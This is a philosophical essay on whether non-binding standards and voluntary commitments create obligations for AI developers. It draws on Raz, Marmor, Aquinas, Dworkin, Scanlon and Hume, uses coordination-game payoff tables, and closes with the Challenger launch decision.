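Himma argues that people should give someone's directives great weight but keep the final decision for themselves, if doing so gets them the benefits of those directives. He points to patients with cancer or AIDS who check their doctor's advice against recent research. He considers this sensible because a generalist can't keep up with every field. But he accepts that a patient who can't competently evaluate the advice may do better to defer, since second-guessing it could be disastrous. He leaves it as an empirical question how often people are in this position.

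His argument is more convincing for patients than for developers. Patients have a strong interest in controlling their own treatment, and they suffer if they get it wrong. A developer has commercial reasons to release its model, so it is likely to override the standard most often just before a launch, when its judgement is least reliable. This gives developers a reason to decide in advance to follow the standard, or at least to let somebody outside the launch team decide on exceptions.

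Nobody has figures like 80 and 90 for real release decisions. A developer that holds a model back usually doesn't learn whether releasing it would have caused harm, and one that releases a dangerous model may see no harm for months. This matters because Raz's account requires that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, and Placani (2021) doubts that they feasibly can. A developer would have to judge a standards body by indirect signs, such as whether its members have found flaws that companies missed and whether it corrects its own mistakes.

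### Advice that gives a presumptive reason

The pre-emption thesis suits authorities that issue orders, but non-binding bodies mostly advise. In *Soft Law, Authoritative Advice and Non-binding Agreements*, Marmor (2019) finds it puzzling that a directive could be non-binding. He suggests that when authorities advise people, they purport to give them *presumptive reasons*. In a preprint of the article, he offers this as a model for the non-binding directives of international authorities.

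A presumptive reason resembles a presumption in law. A jury has to treat a defendant as innocent unless the prosecution proves otherwise. Similarly, a developer with a presumptive reason to get an outside evaluation should get one unless it finds a good enough reason not to. It doesn't first have to satisfy itself that the evaluation is worth having, and if it investigates and can't decide, it should still get the evaluation.

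A command leaves a developer less room for judgement than advice does. If a legitimate authority has ordered an evaluation, the developer can't refuse merely because it has concluded that its model doesn't need one. If the authority has only advised the evaluation, that conclusion can justify declining, if the developer has good grounds for it.

Unlike ordinary evidence, a presumptive reason settles what a developer should do while still undecided. A paper reporting that outside evaluators find faults that company staff miss would count in favour of an evaluation, but it would not settle what the developer should do in the meantime.

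In the invented example, a developer that treats the standard as a presumption follows it unless it can identify a specific mistake. If it recognises five mistakes and otherwise follows the standard, it makes 95 correct decisions, compared with 90 if it is commanded to follow the standard every time and does so. A body might therefore choose to advise rather than command because developers know things about their own models that its members don't. It would have less reason to do so if developers were overconfident, since they might then make only 86 correct decisions. Bodies also advise for less admirable reasons, for example because their members couldn't agree on anything stronger.

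Marmor's claim is about what authorities *purport* to do, so it leaves open whether they succeed. A committee with no expertise can give the same advice as an expert body without giving anyone a reason to presume that it is right. The presumption has to rest on something besides the advice, such as the body having a better record than the developer. Marmor thinks something very similar happens in non-binding agreements, although these also make the parties accountable to each other.

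### Whether knowing better gives anyone a right to direct others

Himma denies that having the better record gives a body a right to tell anyone what to do. A patient may have excellent reasons to follow her doctor's instructions, but those reasons don't give the doctor a right to rule her or create a moral duty for her to comply.

He makes the same point about an adviser who is never wrong about what morality requires and always tells people to do it. You ought to do everything this adviser says, but not *because* the adviser says it, since you were already obliged to do it. On this argument, even a perfect standards body would only record existing duties.

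Raz objects to the idea that authorities make no difference to what people have reason to do, because that idea can't explain how authorities settle questions such as which side of the road to drive on. Himma agrees that a driver on the wrong side does wrong, but says this is because the driver endangers people who are following the rule. On his account, the rule triggers the duty not to endanger other people, and it matters who issued the rule only because other drivers will follow rules from that source.

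Raz goes further. He writes that "what is validly required by legitimate authority is one's duty", even if the person previously had only sufficient reason to do it. If he is right, a body that meets his test for legitimate authority could turn a sensible precaution into an obligation.

Suppose the standard tells the developer to hold back a model that is actually safe, and the developer has no way to recognise the mistake. On Raz's account, the developer still has a duty to hold the model back, because it does better by always following the standard than by choosing when to follow it. A speed limit similarly applies even on a stretch of road where driving faster would be safe. But if the standard is only evidence about a duty that depends on the facts, the developer has misleading evidence of a duty it doesn't have. Holding the model back would be sensible, but releasing it wouldn't wrong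 anyone.

Raz's answer seems to move too quickly from what it is wise to do to what someone owes. If an investor would make more money by always following a certain newsletter, she would be foolish to ignore it, but she doesn't owe it to anyone to buy the shares. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, holds that even if following someone's directives would help people act on the reasons they already have, that is the wrong kind of reason to give that person authority over them. On his view, to have authority is to have the standing to make demands of people and hold them to account. If you are stepping on someone's foot, she can demand that you move, and she needs no special expertise. Expertise alone wouldn't give her that standing on other matters. A developer that ignores good advice from a committee of experts therefore hasn't necessarily wronged the committee.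 Its members can still criticise the developer for endangering the public, but on Darwall's view anyone else can too.

Himma has another counterexample, an imaginary country called Coercia. Its officials always enact what people have most reason to do, but they despise the citizens as an inferior race and never listen to them. The citizens would do better by following the law than by relying on their own judgement, so if meeting the normal justification thesis is sufficient for legitimacy, the regime is legitimate. Himma thinks it plainly isn't. The example is an objection to a right to rule by force, which non-binding bodies don't claim, so it is less damaging to a committee that only advises. But a committee that never consults the people its standards affect may have trouble showing that it knows their interests.

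Star and Delmas side with Raz on what they consider Darwall's strongest criticism, but they start from a less demanding idea of authority than Raz or Darwall does. They take practical authority to be only authority about what to do, as distinct from what to believe. Star connects this with a view he developed with Stephen Kearns, that reasons for action are evidence about what one ought to do. If that is correct, a reliable body with no right to direct a developer can still give it a reason to act, because the body's recommendation is strong evidence of what the developer ought to do. This blurs Enoch's distinction between giving someone a reason and pointing one out. It doesn't follow that the body has created an obligation, just as a positive test result is new evidence that a patient has a disease but doesn't cause the disease.

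### Whether advice changes the duty or only the blame

Suppose that last year a developer released a model that could break into hospital networks. The developer had tested the model carefully, but no test then available would have revealed this ability. Since then, a standards body has published a cheap test that reveals it. This year the developer ignores the test and releases another model with the same ability. The developer is obviously more to blame this time, and there are two possible reasons for this.

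If duties depend on the facts, including facts that nobody knows, the developer had a duty not to release either model. On this view, the publication changed only how much blame the developer deserves, by removing the excellent excuse it had last year.

If duties depend on the evidence people have or could reasonably get, the developer did nothing wrong last year, but the publication has since changed what the developer ought to do.

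Himma says that someone is culpable for an act if and only if the act violates an obligation. Taken strictly, this rules out the first explanation, because it leaves no room for a fully excused breach. The claim seems too strong. If a host hands a guest a drink that someone else has poisoned, and she has every reason to think it is safe, she may have violated a duty even though nobody should blame her.

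The evidence-based explanation is still the better one for the prior safety duty, because that duty forbids *unreasonable* risks. Whether a risk is unreasonable depends partly on what a careful person could have found out. A builder who uses a material that all the available research suggests is safe doesn't impose an unreasonable risk, even if the material later proves toxic. A builder who keeps using it after a safety institute has published evidence of the danger does impose one. Expert advice can therefore change what this duty requires, not just remove an excuse for breaking it.

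Expert advice changes what a developer ought to do by triggering a more general duty that the developer already had. If a body publishes a test that developers have good grounds to trust, they have a duty to use it, but they would have the same duty if a journalist had published the test and they had equally good grounds to trust it. Similarly, when a body recommends a precaution without giving reasons, and its good record is the only evidence that the precaution is needed, a forecaster with an equally good record could have put developers in the same position.

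Developers also have a duty to inform themselves. Himma argues that people can't have a duty to hold a particular belief, because they can't choose how evidence strikes them. But they can choose whether to look for evidence, and he thinks they owe that effort to anyone their beliefs may affect. A developer that has never read a relevant standard may breach this duty even if its model turns out to be harmless. The breach is harder to excuse once the standard is published, because reading a short document takes far less work than a programme of research.

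### Developers A, B and C

B already had a duty to test its model. If the body has evidence that outside testers find dangers that a company's own staff miss, B may now have a duty to use outside testers too.

If C has good evidence that its own method is as safe as an outside evaluation, it can rebut the presumption in favour of the recommendation, and the body's expertise alone doesn't oblige it to get an outside evaluation. But C's confidence in its method may be mistaken, and companies with poor methods are often just as confident. C should at least find out why the body prefers outsiders and check whether its own method has the weaknesses the body is worried about. If C can't tell whether its method is as safe, it should follow the recommendation, even if someone who knew all the facts would see that it didn't need to.

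Developer A has endorsed the standard, which may be a sensible way to limit its own discretion before a launch. But endorsing the standard doesn't make the body that wrote it more reliable. If A learns that the body's tests miss serious dangers, A's safety duty requires it to do more than meet the standard.

The case for deferring is weaker if the body's members are the companies it advises. They may know more about advanced models than anyone else, and by pooling their experience they can correct mistakes that one company would make alone. But they probably share assumptions as well as knowledge, and if so, a developer's agreement with the standard is little evidence that the standard is right. They also have an interest in what the standard permits. If they let that interest shape the standard, they violate the dependence thesis, because a company's wish to release a model sooner doesn't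 make the risk to other people more reasonable.

A good overall record can hide which kinds of mistakes a standards body makes. Suppose an independent body's standard and the companies' own are each right 90 times out of 100. The independent body's 10 mistakes are 5 dangerous releases and 5 needless delays, while the companies' body approves 9 dangerous releases and causes 1 needless delay. The second standard is much more dangerous to people outside the companies. The test in the normal justification thesis is how well someone complies with their reasons, so a proper comparison would have to count serious mistakes more heavily than minor ones.

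Developers should therefore weigh such a body's advice according to what it recommends. If rival companies jointly say that a costly precaution is necessary, that is strong evidence, because they would all save money by denying it. It is weaker evidence if the precaution would cost new competitors much more than it costs the members. If the companies say that a precaution is unnecessary, a developer should want to see their reasons, or the opinion of someone who doesn't sell models, before relying on their advice.

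## How a standard can settle what a vague duty requires

Some questions that standards committees settle have no right answer. For example, a developer may have a duty to warn other companies when its model does something dangerous, but an expert couldn't work out from that duty which file format the warning should be in. Once a committee picks a format, developers may have good reason to use that format and no other.

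### Conclusions and determinations

In New Advent's *Question 95. Human law*, an English text of part of the *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas describes two ways of deriving human law from natural law, the basic moral principles that people can grasp by reason. A lawmaker may draw a *conclusion*, as a scientist deduces a result from first principles. For example, "one must not kill" follows from "one should do harm to no man". Or the lawmaker may make a *determination* (in Latin, *determinatio*), which settles a detail the principle leaves open. For example, natural law requires people to punish wrongdoers but leaves them to choose the punishment. Aquinas compares this to a craftsman who knows what a house is in general but still has to give a particular house its shape.

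A determination, now called a *specification*, settles on one of several acceptable ways to fulfil a vague duty. Most standards mix specifications with conclusions. "Don't release a model that can break into hospital networks unless you have effective safeguards" is a conclusion because it follows from the prior safety duty, so a committee that writes it down is recording an existing obligation. "Report serious incidents within 72 hours" is a specification, because 60 or 80 hours would have worked as well. The recommendation that developers get an outside evaluation is harder to classify. It is a conclusion if company staff regularly miss dangers that outsiders find, but a specification if there are several equally safe ways to check a model.

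According to Aquinas, a conclusion has some force from natural law as well as from the statute that contains it, but determinations "have no other force than that of human law". When a parliament sets a 72-hour deadline, the deadline at least has the force of law. A non-binding committee can't give its deadline that force, so its recommendation seems to leave developers' obligations unchanged.

Aquinas also limits how a general duty can be made specific. He calls a human law that departs from natural law a "perversion of law", so a committee could not specify a duty to give prompt warning by allowing two years. He thinks the choice of a specific rule should rest on the judgement of experienced and prudent people, who can often see what is best to decide without being able to prove it. Experts may therefore be right to insist on days rather than months, though their expertise probably won't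 help them choose between 60 hours and 72.

### Whether the missing detail has to come from law

In *Law and Morality*, Gardner (2010) cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré's article "The Dependence of Morality on Law" (1993) for the view that some moral duties are incomplete until an institution supplies a detail. Gardner explains this with the rule of the road. Drivers have a moral reason not to crash into each other, and therefore a reason to drive on the same side, but it makes no moral difference which side they choose. A law that picks the left adds a detail that morality did not supply, and so gives drivers a way to do what they already had reason to do.

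Gardner thinks morality has many gaps of this and other kinds. Moral considerations can conflict in ways that can't be resolved, as perhaps they do when killing one innocent person would prevent the killing of two. Moral concepts can also be too indefinite to settle a case. He thinks the morally best solution is sometimes, but not always, whichever one people can converge on, since convergence reduces mistakes and pointless disputes.

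Gardner is writing about law, but his example also works where there is no law. If everyone in a remote valley keeps left by custom, a visitor must keep left too, even though no legislature chose that side. A committee's decision could create the same duty if enough people followed it, so the argument seems to require an accepted decision rather than a law.

International practice supports this. Guzman and Meyer (2010) argue in *International Soft Law* that one reason states make non-binding agreements is that binding force adds nothing when the parties only need to coordinate. Several states usually want to host the Olympic Games, but once the International Olympic Committee, a non-governmental organisation, has chosen a city, the losing bidders don't stage rival Games. Similarly, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, which had 27 member states when they wrote, harmonises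 ship inspections. Guzman and Meyer explain why states comply, not what they owe, but compliance fills the gap in the road example.

Law has a bigger advantage when people have strong reasons to insist on different answers. Someone who accepts a duty to help pay for public services can't tell from that duty alone whether to contribute a fifth of their income or a third. A committee could recommend a fifth, but many people would pay less, and the others could then reasonably wonder whether a fifth was still their share. A legislature can settle the amount because it can make nearly everyone pay. A recommendation would also settle it if people generally followed it, but without a law they may never do so.

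### Choosing a format for incident reports

Suppose two developers must each choose a format, X or Y, for reporting incidents in which a model did harm or nearly did. If they choose the same format, each can search the other's reports for faults its own models may share. X records more detail, so both using X is worth 4 to each developer, while both using Y is worth 3. If they choose different formats, neither can use the other's reports and both get 0.

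| | Other developer uses X | Other developer uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Developer uses X | 4 each | 0 each |
| Developer uses Y | 0 each | 3 each |

Both would prefer to match on X. But if they are already using Y, a developer that switches alone goes from 3 to 0, so neither has reason to move first. The best choice for each depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the chance that the other developer uses X. Then

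value of choosing X = 4 × *p*

value of choosing Y = 3 × (1 − *p*)

X is better when 4*p* > 3 − 3*p*, which means when *p* is greater than 3/7, or about 43%.

Suppose each developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will use X. X is then worth 1.2 and Y is worth 2.1, so both choose Y. A standards committee then publicly recommends X, and each developer raises its estimate to 60%. X is now worth 2.4 and Y only 1.2, so both switch. The recommendation changed only the developers' expectations. The committee offered no reward and threatened no penalty, and every figure in the table is the same as before.

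The recommendation has to be public. If the committee wrote privately to one developer, that developer would have no reason to expect the other to change, so it would stay with Y. If both know that both have received the recommendation, each can also infer that the other now expects it to choose X and will therefore choose X too, so an estimate of 60% should soon rise towards certainty. The 60% is invented, and experiments would be needed to show how far real announcements change people's expectations.

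The committee has only triggered each developer's existing reason to use a format that the other can read. Its recommendation matters only through its effect on *p*, and a popular piece of software that saved reports in format X by default could have had the same effect. The recommendation looks like a *content-independent reason*, a reason to do what a rule says because the rule says it, whatever it says within limits, because the committee would have succeeded equally well if it had recommended Y, the worse format.

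Whether the developers now have an *obligation* to use X depends on what the figures stand for. If matching formats only saves staff time, a developer that refuses to switch may not be wronging anyone. But if the reports let companies find a fault before it shuts down a hospital, a developer with a duty to warn others has to warn them in a form they can use. It therefore ought to use X once it has good reason to believe the others will.

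Developers may also want different formats. Guzman and Meyer point out that parties can strongly prefer different solutions even though none of them would abandon a solution once it was agreed. Suppose the second developer has built its software around Y, so matching on Y is worth 4 to it and matching on X is worth 3. It should switch to X only if *p* is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. A weak recommendation can then be worse than none. If it raises both developers' estimates from 30% to 50%, the first switches to X and the second stays with Y, so both get 0, whereas without the recommendation they would have matched on Y.

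### When it pays to skip the tests

Safety tests are different because a developer may gain by skipping them whatever its rivals do. This table shows what one developer gains, and the other is in the same position. Each saves money by skipping the tests, but both do better if both test than if neither does, perhaps because an accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry.

| | Other developer tests | Other developer skips |
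|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 3 | 0 |
| Developer skips | 4 | 1 |

If *p* is now the chance that the other developer tests, testing is worth 3*p* and skipping is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, so skipping is better by 1 whatever *p* is. A committee that persuades each developer that the other is 90% likely to test therefore gives neither of them an incentive to test. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party gains by not cooperating although both would be better off if both cooperated. A penalty of more than 1 for skipping would change the choice, but someone such as an insurer or a customer would have to impose it.

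It isn't always obvious whether people face a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. Guzman and Meyer suggest that states sometimes prefer a formal treaty even for what looks like simple coordination, in case it turns out to be a prisoner's dilemma. Incident reporting has elements of both. Developers that intend to report have good reason to use the same format, but a developer with an embarrassing incident may gain by not reporting it, and agreeing on a format doesn't remove that incentive.

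The figures don't show whether the committee's recommendation changes anyone's duty, because they cover only what developers gain and not the harm a dangerous model might do to other people. If releasing an untested model would put those people at unreasonable risk, each developer already had a duty to test it, even if every rival skipped the tests, just as a haulage company may not send out lorries with worn brakes merely because its competitors do. The recommendation then records an existing duty but gives developers no incentive to fulfil it.

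A developer might reply that if it delays a release for testing and loses customers to a careless rival, the public will be less safe than if it hadn't delayed. That could be true in a particular case, and it might affect how long a delay is reasonable. But any developer can say this about its rivals, so we should want better evidence than the developer's own word.

The recommendation can also add to the duty. Suppose three sets of tests are equally good at finding dangers, and the committee picks one so that customers can compare models. If most developers adopt it, a developer that uses another set prevents its customers from making that comparison. It may owe them the common tests, depending on how much they need the comparison. Fairness to the companies that already bear the cost might be another reason to adopt them. The developer's duty can change in this way even though it would still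 save money by skipping the tests.

### Dworkin's argument from salience

In *A New Philosophy for International Law*, a 2011 lecture in Buenos Aires, Ronald Dworkin argued that states can have a duty to join a practice they never agreed to. He rejected the view that international law rests on states' consent. On the usual doctrine, a custom counts as law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it, but then they must already have some other way to tell what the law requires. Treaties don't solve the problem either, since we can still ask why promises create obligations. Cudworth raised much the same objection to the idea that commands create obligations.

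Dworkin starts instead from a duty that states have before they agree to anything. Governments claim a moral right to rule, and they owe their power partly to an international system with serious defects. Under that system, a government can terrorise its citizens while other states have no right to rescue them. States also find it nearly impossible to act together on problems such as climate change, which he describes as prisoner's dilemmas. A government that depends on this system has a duty to help repair it, because otherwise its claim to rule is weaker. But many practices would help if every state adopted them, and the duty doesn't determine which one a state should adopt.

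Dworkin therefore adds a duty of salience. Svantesson's *A Reply to a Reply* quotes the fullest statement of it, from Dworkin's posthumous article. When a significant number of states, with a significant combined population, have developed an agreed code of practice, other states have a *prima facie* duty to subscribe to it, which stronger considerations can override. The duty holds only if wider adoption would improve the legitimacy of both the subscribing state and the international order as a whole. Dworkin said that we should think of the United Nations as an "engine of salience" rather than as a big treaty that binds the states that joined it.

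If the argument applies to AI developers, it would give B and C a reason to join a code that other companies had accepted. But Dworkin's duty to mitigate comes from a government's claim to rule, which companies do not make. For developers, the argument would have to start from the prior safety duty. Perhaps no company can keep the risks from advanced models reasonable by itself, for example because many companies' models share a fault and each company sees only its own incidents. If so, each company would have some duty to support an arrangement that could control those risks. That seems plausible, though more controversial than the claim that a company must test its own models.

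It also matters who accepts a standard, and Dworkin looks at populations as well as governments. For a climate regime that could be enforced against every state, he proposed requiring four majorities: of votes in the General Assembly, of the world's people as represented there, of the Security Council, and of its permanent members. A mere duty to join a code presumably requires less. Still, six companies that agree on a safety code may account for most of the world's advanced models without representing the people at risk from them.

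The law professor Adam Chilton, whose criticisms Svantesson sets out and answers, objects that Dworkin doesn't explain why a state should join when it stands to lose by cooperating. Some states might gain from a warmer climate, for instance. Svantesson doubts that any state can count on gaining, and adds that a prima facie duty leaves room to consider what a state's own citizens want. For developers, Dworkin's proviso is a better answer, because it means a company has no duty to join a code if its joining would not improve anything. This would excuse a company whose models are too weak to be dangerous, if the code would make it pay for tests that protect nobody.

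Another of Chilton's objections is harder to answer. If courts hold states to more than they thought they had agreed to, states will block even weak language in future negotiations. Svantesson replies that international agreements are usually so vague that states can't have had a precise interpretation in mind. But vagueness seems to make the problem worse, because a party that signs a vague text has more to fear from how others will interpret it. AI companies that expected a voluntary code to create duties would have the same motive to keep demanding terms out of it.

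### Rival standards and standards nobody follows

A second committee can recommend Y after the first has recommended X. Suppose both developers still have the same payoffs, as in the first table, but now differ in what they expect each other to do. The first thinks there is a 50% chance that the second will use X, so it chooses X, which has an expected value of 2, against 1.5 for Y. The second thinks there is only a 35% chance that the first will use X, so it chooses Y, which has an expected value of 1.95, against 1.4 for X. Each has followed a reputable standard, but neither can read the other's reports.

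In this situation, neither developer has a duty to follow X or Y in particular. They still have a duty to warn each other, and the sensible way to fulfil it is to talk, or to publish reports in both formats until one format prevails. Standards bodies should also consider that publishing a slightly better format may do more harm than leaving everyone with the old one.

Rival standards do less damage when developers don't all need to follow the same one. If two sets of tests are each good enough to find the dangers, some companies can use one and some the other. The risk is that companies will choose whichever set is more lenient. They do nothing wrong by choosing it if it is adequate, but if it misses serious dangers, they have to do more than pass its tests.

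A standard that nobody follows cannot settle what a vague duty requires in this way. When *p* stays near zero, a developer that adopts format X warns nobody, however good the format is. Any existing duties the standard records still apply.

A standard can gain followers only if someone adopts it first, and neither the table nor the duty of salience explains why anyone should. A duty that arises only once a significant number have joined can't apply to the earliest to join. Going first may still be in a developer's interest. Suppose the two developers have been matching on Y, one switches to X, and the other follows a month later. If the values in the table are monthly, the first developer loses 3 in the first month and gains 1 in each later month, so it breaks even after four months. But it must be fairly confident that the other will follow, and the other also loses 3 in the first month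 without having been consulted. A public offer to switch on a set date if the other does too would avoid most of these losses.

### Developer C's equally safe method

Developer C's own method already meets the prior safety duty. When a body specifies one of several acceptable options, the others become unacceptable only if people need to choose the same one. To extend Aquinas's building example, doors of several heights might suit a house equally well, but once the builders have put up the frames, doors made 10 centimetres taller won't fit. A carpenter working alone on a garden shed can still choose any height that suits it.

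C's duty therefore depends on how other people use evaluation results. Hospitals might use outside evaluators' scores to decide which model to buy, or evaluators might discover new dangers by comparing many companies' models. If so, C's method is as safe as the recommended one but less useful, because nobody can compare its results with the rest. C may then have a duty to provide comparable results, at least if people would rely on them for something important. Running a few of the common tests and publishing the scores in the usual form might be enough, and should cost far less than a full evaluation.

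If people use evaluations only to check that each model is safe, C's method leaves nothing out, and other developers' choice of outside evaluators gives C no reason of this kind to do the same. Following them may still be prudent, for example if courts presume that firms meeting the standard took reasonable care. A committee that cares only about safety could also make C's choice easier by recommending a result instead of a method. It might ask every developer to show that its checks find at least 95 of 100 faults the committee has planted in a test model, and let each company decide who runs the checks.

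## Obligations that come from joining or taking part

Developer A endorsed the standard and Developer C did not. If both skip the outside evaluation, people will probably say that A broke its word, while C only declined to follow advice. Anyone who shares Murphy's doubts about Raz's account of normative powers needs another explanation of why breaking one's word is wrong. David Hume and T. M. Scanlon offer two of the best-known explanations.

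### Why promises bind

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that promising is a human invention. He thought that neither resolving to do something nor any other act of the mind obliges you to do it. But people do better if they can exchange a favour now for a favour later, so they adopt a form of words, such as "I promise", and anyone who uses it and fails to perform loses other people's trust. At first this gives people only a selfish reason to keep promises. Keeping them becomes a moral matter because people see that everyone benefits from the practice and disapprove of those who undermine it.

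On this account, someone who says "I promise" while secretly planning to break the promise is still bound. Hume made exceptions for people who don't know what the words mean and for people who make it obvious that they are joking.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds that promises can bind even where no practice of promising exists. Suppose two strangers with no common language are on opposite banks of a river, and each has the other's hunting weapon. One shows by gestures that he will throw hers back if she throws his first. She does, and he walks away. He has wronged her, even if neither has heard of promising.

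Scanlon's explanation is that he gave her an assurance. Somewhat simplified, his principle has four conditions:

- The speaker deliberately leads the listener to expect that the speaker will do something unless the listener agrees otherwise.
- The speaker knows that the listener wants to be assured of this.
- The speaker is trying to give that assurance and has good reason to think the attempt has succeeded.
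- Each of them knows all this about the other.

The speaker must then do it unless the listener consents to a change or the speaker has some special justification.

Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace have argued that this explanation is circular. The listener needs a reason to believe the speaker will keep the promise even when it becomes inconvenient. If the reason is that the speaker will be obliged to, the obligation has to exist before the listener can be assured, but on Scanlon's account it exists only because the listener has been assured. They suggest that a social practice of promising can supply the reason, so a full account may need both Hume's account and Scanlon's.

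The two accounts also differ over companies that nobody trusts. If everyone expects a developer to break its word, it has no good reason to think it has assured anyone. Taken strictly, Scanlon's principle would not oblige it to keep its word, and a developer could escape such obligations by getting a bad reputation. Hume can say that the developer is still bound because it used the words of a promise.

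### "Voluntary", "we intend" and "we may revise this"

Companies often describe their safety commitments as voluntary. This could mean that nobody forced them to commit, which is true of every valid promise and doesn't make the promise less binding. It could also mean that they may stop whenever they like. A company that wants readers to take the word in the second sense should say so clearly, as Hume's joker makes clear that he doesn't intend to be bound.

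A commitment can still bind morally when the people making it say it isn't legally enforceable. Klass (2020) describes one view of contract law in *Promise, Agreement, Contract*, on which courts enforce moral obligations that people already have because of their agreement. On that view, the obligation would remain even if courts didn't enforce it. Most contracts never reach a court anyway, as Emens (2025) points out in *Bound*.

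A statement of intention is weaker than a promise. Suppose A's website reads, "We intend to commission outside evaluations." Hume would say that this announces a resolution, and resolutions don't bind. Scanlon would probably agree that it isn't a promise. But he thinks that if we lead others to expect something, and they would suffer a significant loss by counting on it, we must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss, even if we never promised anything. We can do what they expected, warn them in time or compensate them. So A may drop its plan, but it should warn a hospital that has arranged its security around the evaluations. If the hospital had asked whether it could count on them, and A had replied "That is certainly our intention", the word "intention" would be a weak excuse for dropping them.

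Many companies publish policies that they reserve the right to revise. Suppose company A's policy requires an outside evaluation of every upgrade, and a hospital installs A's model because of it. A later deletes the requirement, and the next day it installs an upgrade that no outsider has tested. A has always complied with the policy in force at the time. But the hospital could reasonably assume that A had reserved the right to revise the policy so that it could improve its tests as it learned more. Instead, A used that right to avoid a test it had led the hospital to expect.

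If A had warned readers that it might drop any precaution without notice, the hospital would have a weaker complaint, but it would also have had less reason to choose A's model. A cannot fairly use the assurance to win customers and then cite a revision clause to show that it never gave one.

### Agreements between developers

Marmor thinks that non-binding agreements, such as a joint statement signed by several developers, still give each party a presumptive reason to do what it agreed to do. According to the preprint *Soft Law, Authoritative Advice, and Nonbinding Agreements*, they also create special relations of mutual accountability.

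One natural reading of the combination is that a signatory may depart from the agreement for good reasons but must explain them to the others. If A skips an evaluation because a newer test has made it redundant, A owes an answer to any co-signatory that asks why. Promises are usually stricter. If you have promised to drive a friend to the airport, you can't back out merely because you have found a better use for your morning and are willing to explain it.

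Jiménez notes that some philosophers think only people who commit themselves jointly are in a position to demand that the others conform. A company that privately resolves to follow a standard doesn't become accountable in this way.

There is some evidence that businesses take non-binding documents seriously. In *Faux Contracts*, Hwang (2019) examines why companies negotiating a merger sign early agreements that they often can't or won't enforce. Her interviews suggest that these agreements help the two sides build enough trust to invest further in the deal. Reputation also matters, but mainly with the other side rather than in the wider market. Her findings fit Scanlon's idea that people can assure each other without the courts, but they don't show that the companies owe it to each other to keep the agreement. The companies may keep it only because they want the merger to go ahead.

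### Who can complain about a broken public commitment

You can find out whom you owe a promise to by asking who could release you from it. If you promise your sister that you will feed her cat, she can let you off but your neighbour can't.

Suppose six companies publicly commit to getting outside evaluations, and then all agree on a private call to stop. They have released each other, so none of them has let another down. But because they announced the commitment to the press, it seems that people outside the group still have grounds for complaint, which suggests that the companies did not owe the evaluations only to each other.

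Users are more plausible candidates. Scanlon's account fits well when a customer asked about testing and chose a developer because of its commitment, since the developer knew what assurance the customer wanted and set out to give it. But this reasoning doesn't cover customers who had never heard of the commitment. Nor can one customer release the developer from what it owes another.

Most of the people at risk aren't customers. Someone might use a model to shut down a hospital's computers while a patient who has never heard of the developer is there. The developer plausibly owes her whatever its prior safety duty requires, whether or not it has made a commitment. If it instead owed her the evaluation because of a promise to her, it would presumably need her consent, and that of everyone else on earth, before changing the test, so it could never replace a bad test with a better one.

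A commitment can still affect people who have never heard of it. Suppose legislators drop a bill that would have required outside evaluations because the companies have said they will get them anyway. The patient then lacks a protection she would otherwise have had. If the companies encouraged the legislators to rely on them, they are in much the same position as Macdonald, who lowered the rope and could no longer let go. This argument works only if the bill had a real chance of passing. But companies that made a commitment in order to stop a bill can hardly say they didn't expect legislators to rely on it.

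### Ladd and Davis on codes of ethics

*Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) reports that by 1915 every major engineering organisation in the United States had a code of ethics. Under the American Institute of Electrical Engineers' 1912 code, an engineer's first professional obligation was to protect the interest of a client or employer, while duties to the public were mostly to educate it. Under later codes, engineers were to "hold paramount" the public's safety, health and welfare.

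An engineer in 1913 who put a client's profits ahead of people's lives would seem to have done wrong, even though the engineering societies hadn't yet revised their codes. The philosopher John Ladd thought that an organised body can't create ethics by adopting a code. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Objections to and Mischievous Side Effects of Codes of Ethics* (2015), he complained that codes "confuse ethics with law-making". Lawmakers make rules and enforce them, while people settle ethical questions by deliberation and argument. An engineering society therefore can't settle whether taking bribes is wrong by holding a vote, the way it can set its membership fee.

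Michael Davis argues that a code can create moral obligations without anyone voting on morality. In *Teaching Ethics Across the Engineering Curriculum*, Davis (1999) separates ordinary morality, which is the same for everyone, from the special standards that members of a group want each other to follow. He calls a practice *cooperative* when the benefits that justify each participant in following its rules depend at least partly on the others following them too. Breaking the rules while the others keep them is cheating, because it takes unfair advantage of the others, and cheating is wrong, other things being equal. A code that defines such a practice therefore has much the same moral status as a valid promise for anyone who voluntarily takes part, even if they never promised anything.

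Ladd and Davis disagree less than they seem to, because on Davis's account the society's vote doesn't create the duty to follow the code. People already had a duty not to cheat, and once enough of them follow the code, that duty requires each of them to follow it. In Enoch's terms, their compliance triggers the existing duty. The vote matters because it helps engineers predict which rules the others will follow.

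### Robert Lund and the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Robert Lund had to decide whether to approve the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. He was vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets. According to Luegenbiehl and Davis, he had earlier chaired a meeting of engineers who unanimously recommended against launching the next morning. They were worried about the O-rings that sealed the booster segments. On earlier flights, the O-rings had eroded most in the coldest weather. Thiokol had done almost no testing below 40°F (about 4°C), and the launch site would be close to freezing.

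The Space Center wanted to launch but wouldn't do so without Thiokol's approval. Lund repeated his objections. His boss, Jerald Mason, then asked him to think like a manager. Davis, in a version of the story reproduced in Cleveland State University's *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, gives Mason's probable words as "Take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat." Lund approved the launch. An O-ring failed, and the shuttle exploded during lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

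Luegenbiehl and Davis compare Lund's obligation to one that the law imposes on people because they have taken a benefit, which in his case was claiming to be an engineer. They don't think he was bound by a promise, and refusing to join any society that had a code would not have excused him.

To explain that benefit, they ask what engineering would be like if engineers didn't generally put public safety first. An engineer who refused to approve something dangerous would be expressing a personal qualm, and her employer could replace her with someone who didn't share it. Because engineers do generally put safety first, she can refuse *as an engineer*, with some hope that her employer will back down and other engineers will support her. Lund made an exception to protect his own job and his company's business with the Space Center. If every engineer could make exceptions for reasons like these,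 the practice would collapse. By giving in, Lund let down the engineers whose conduct had made it possible for him to refuse.

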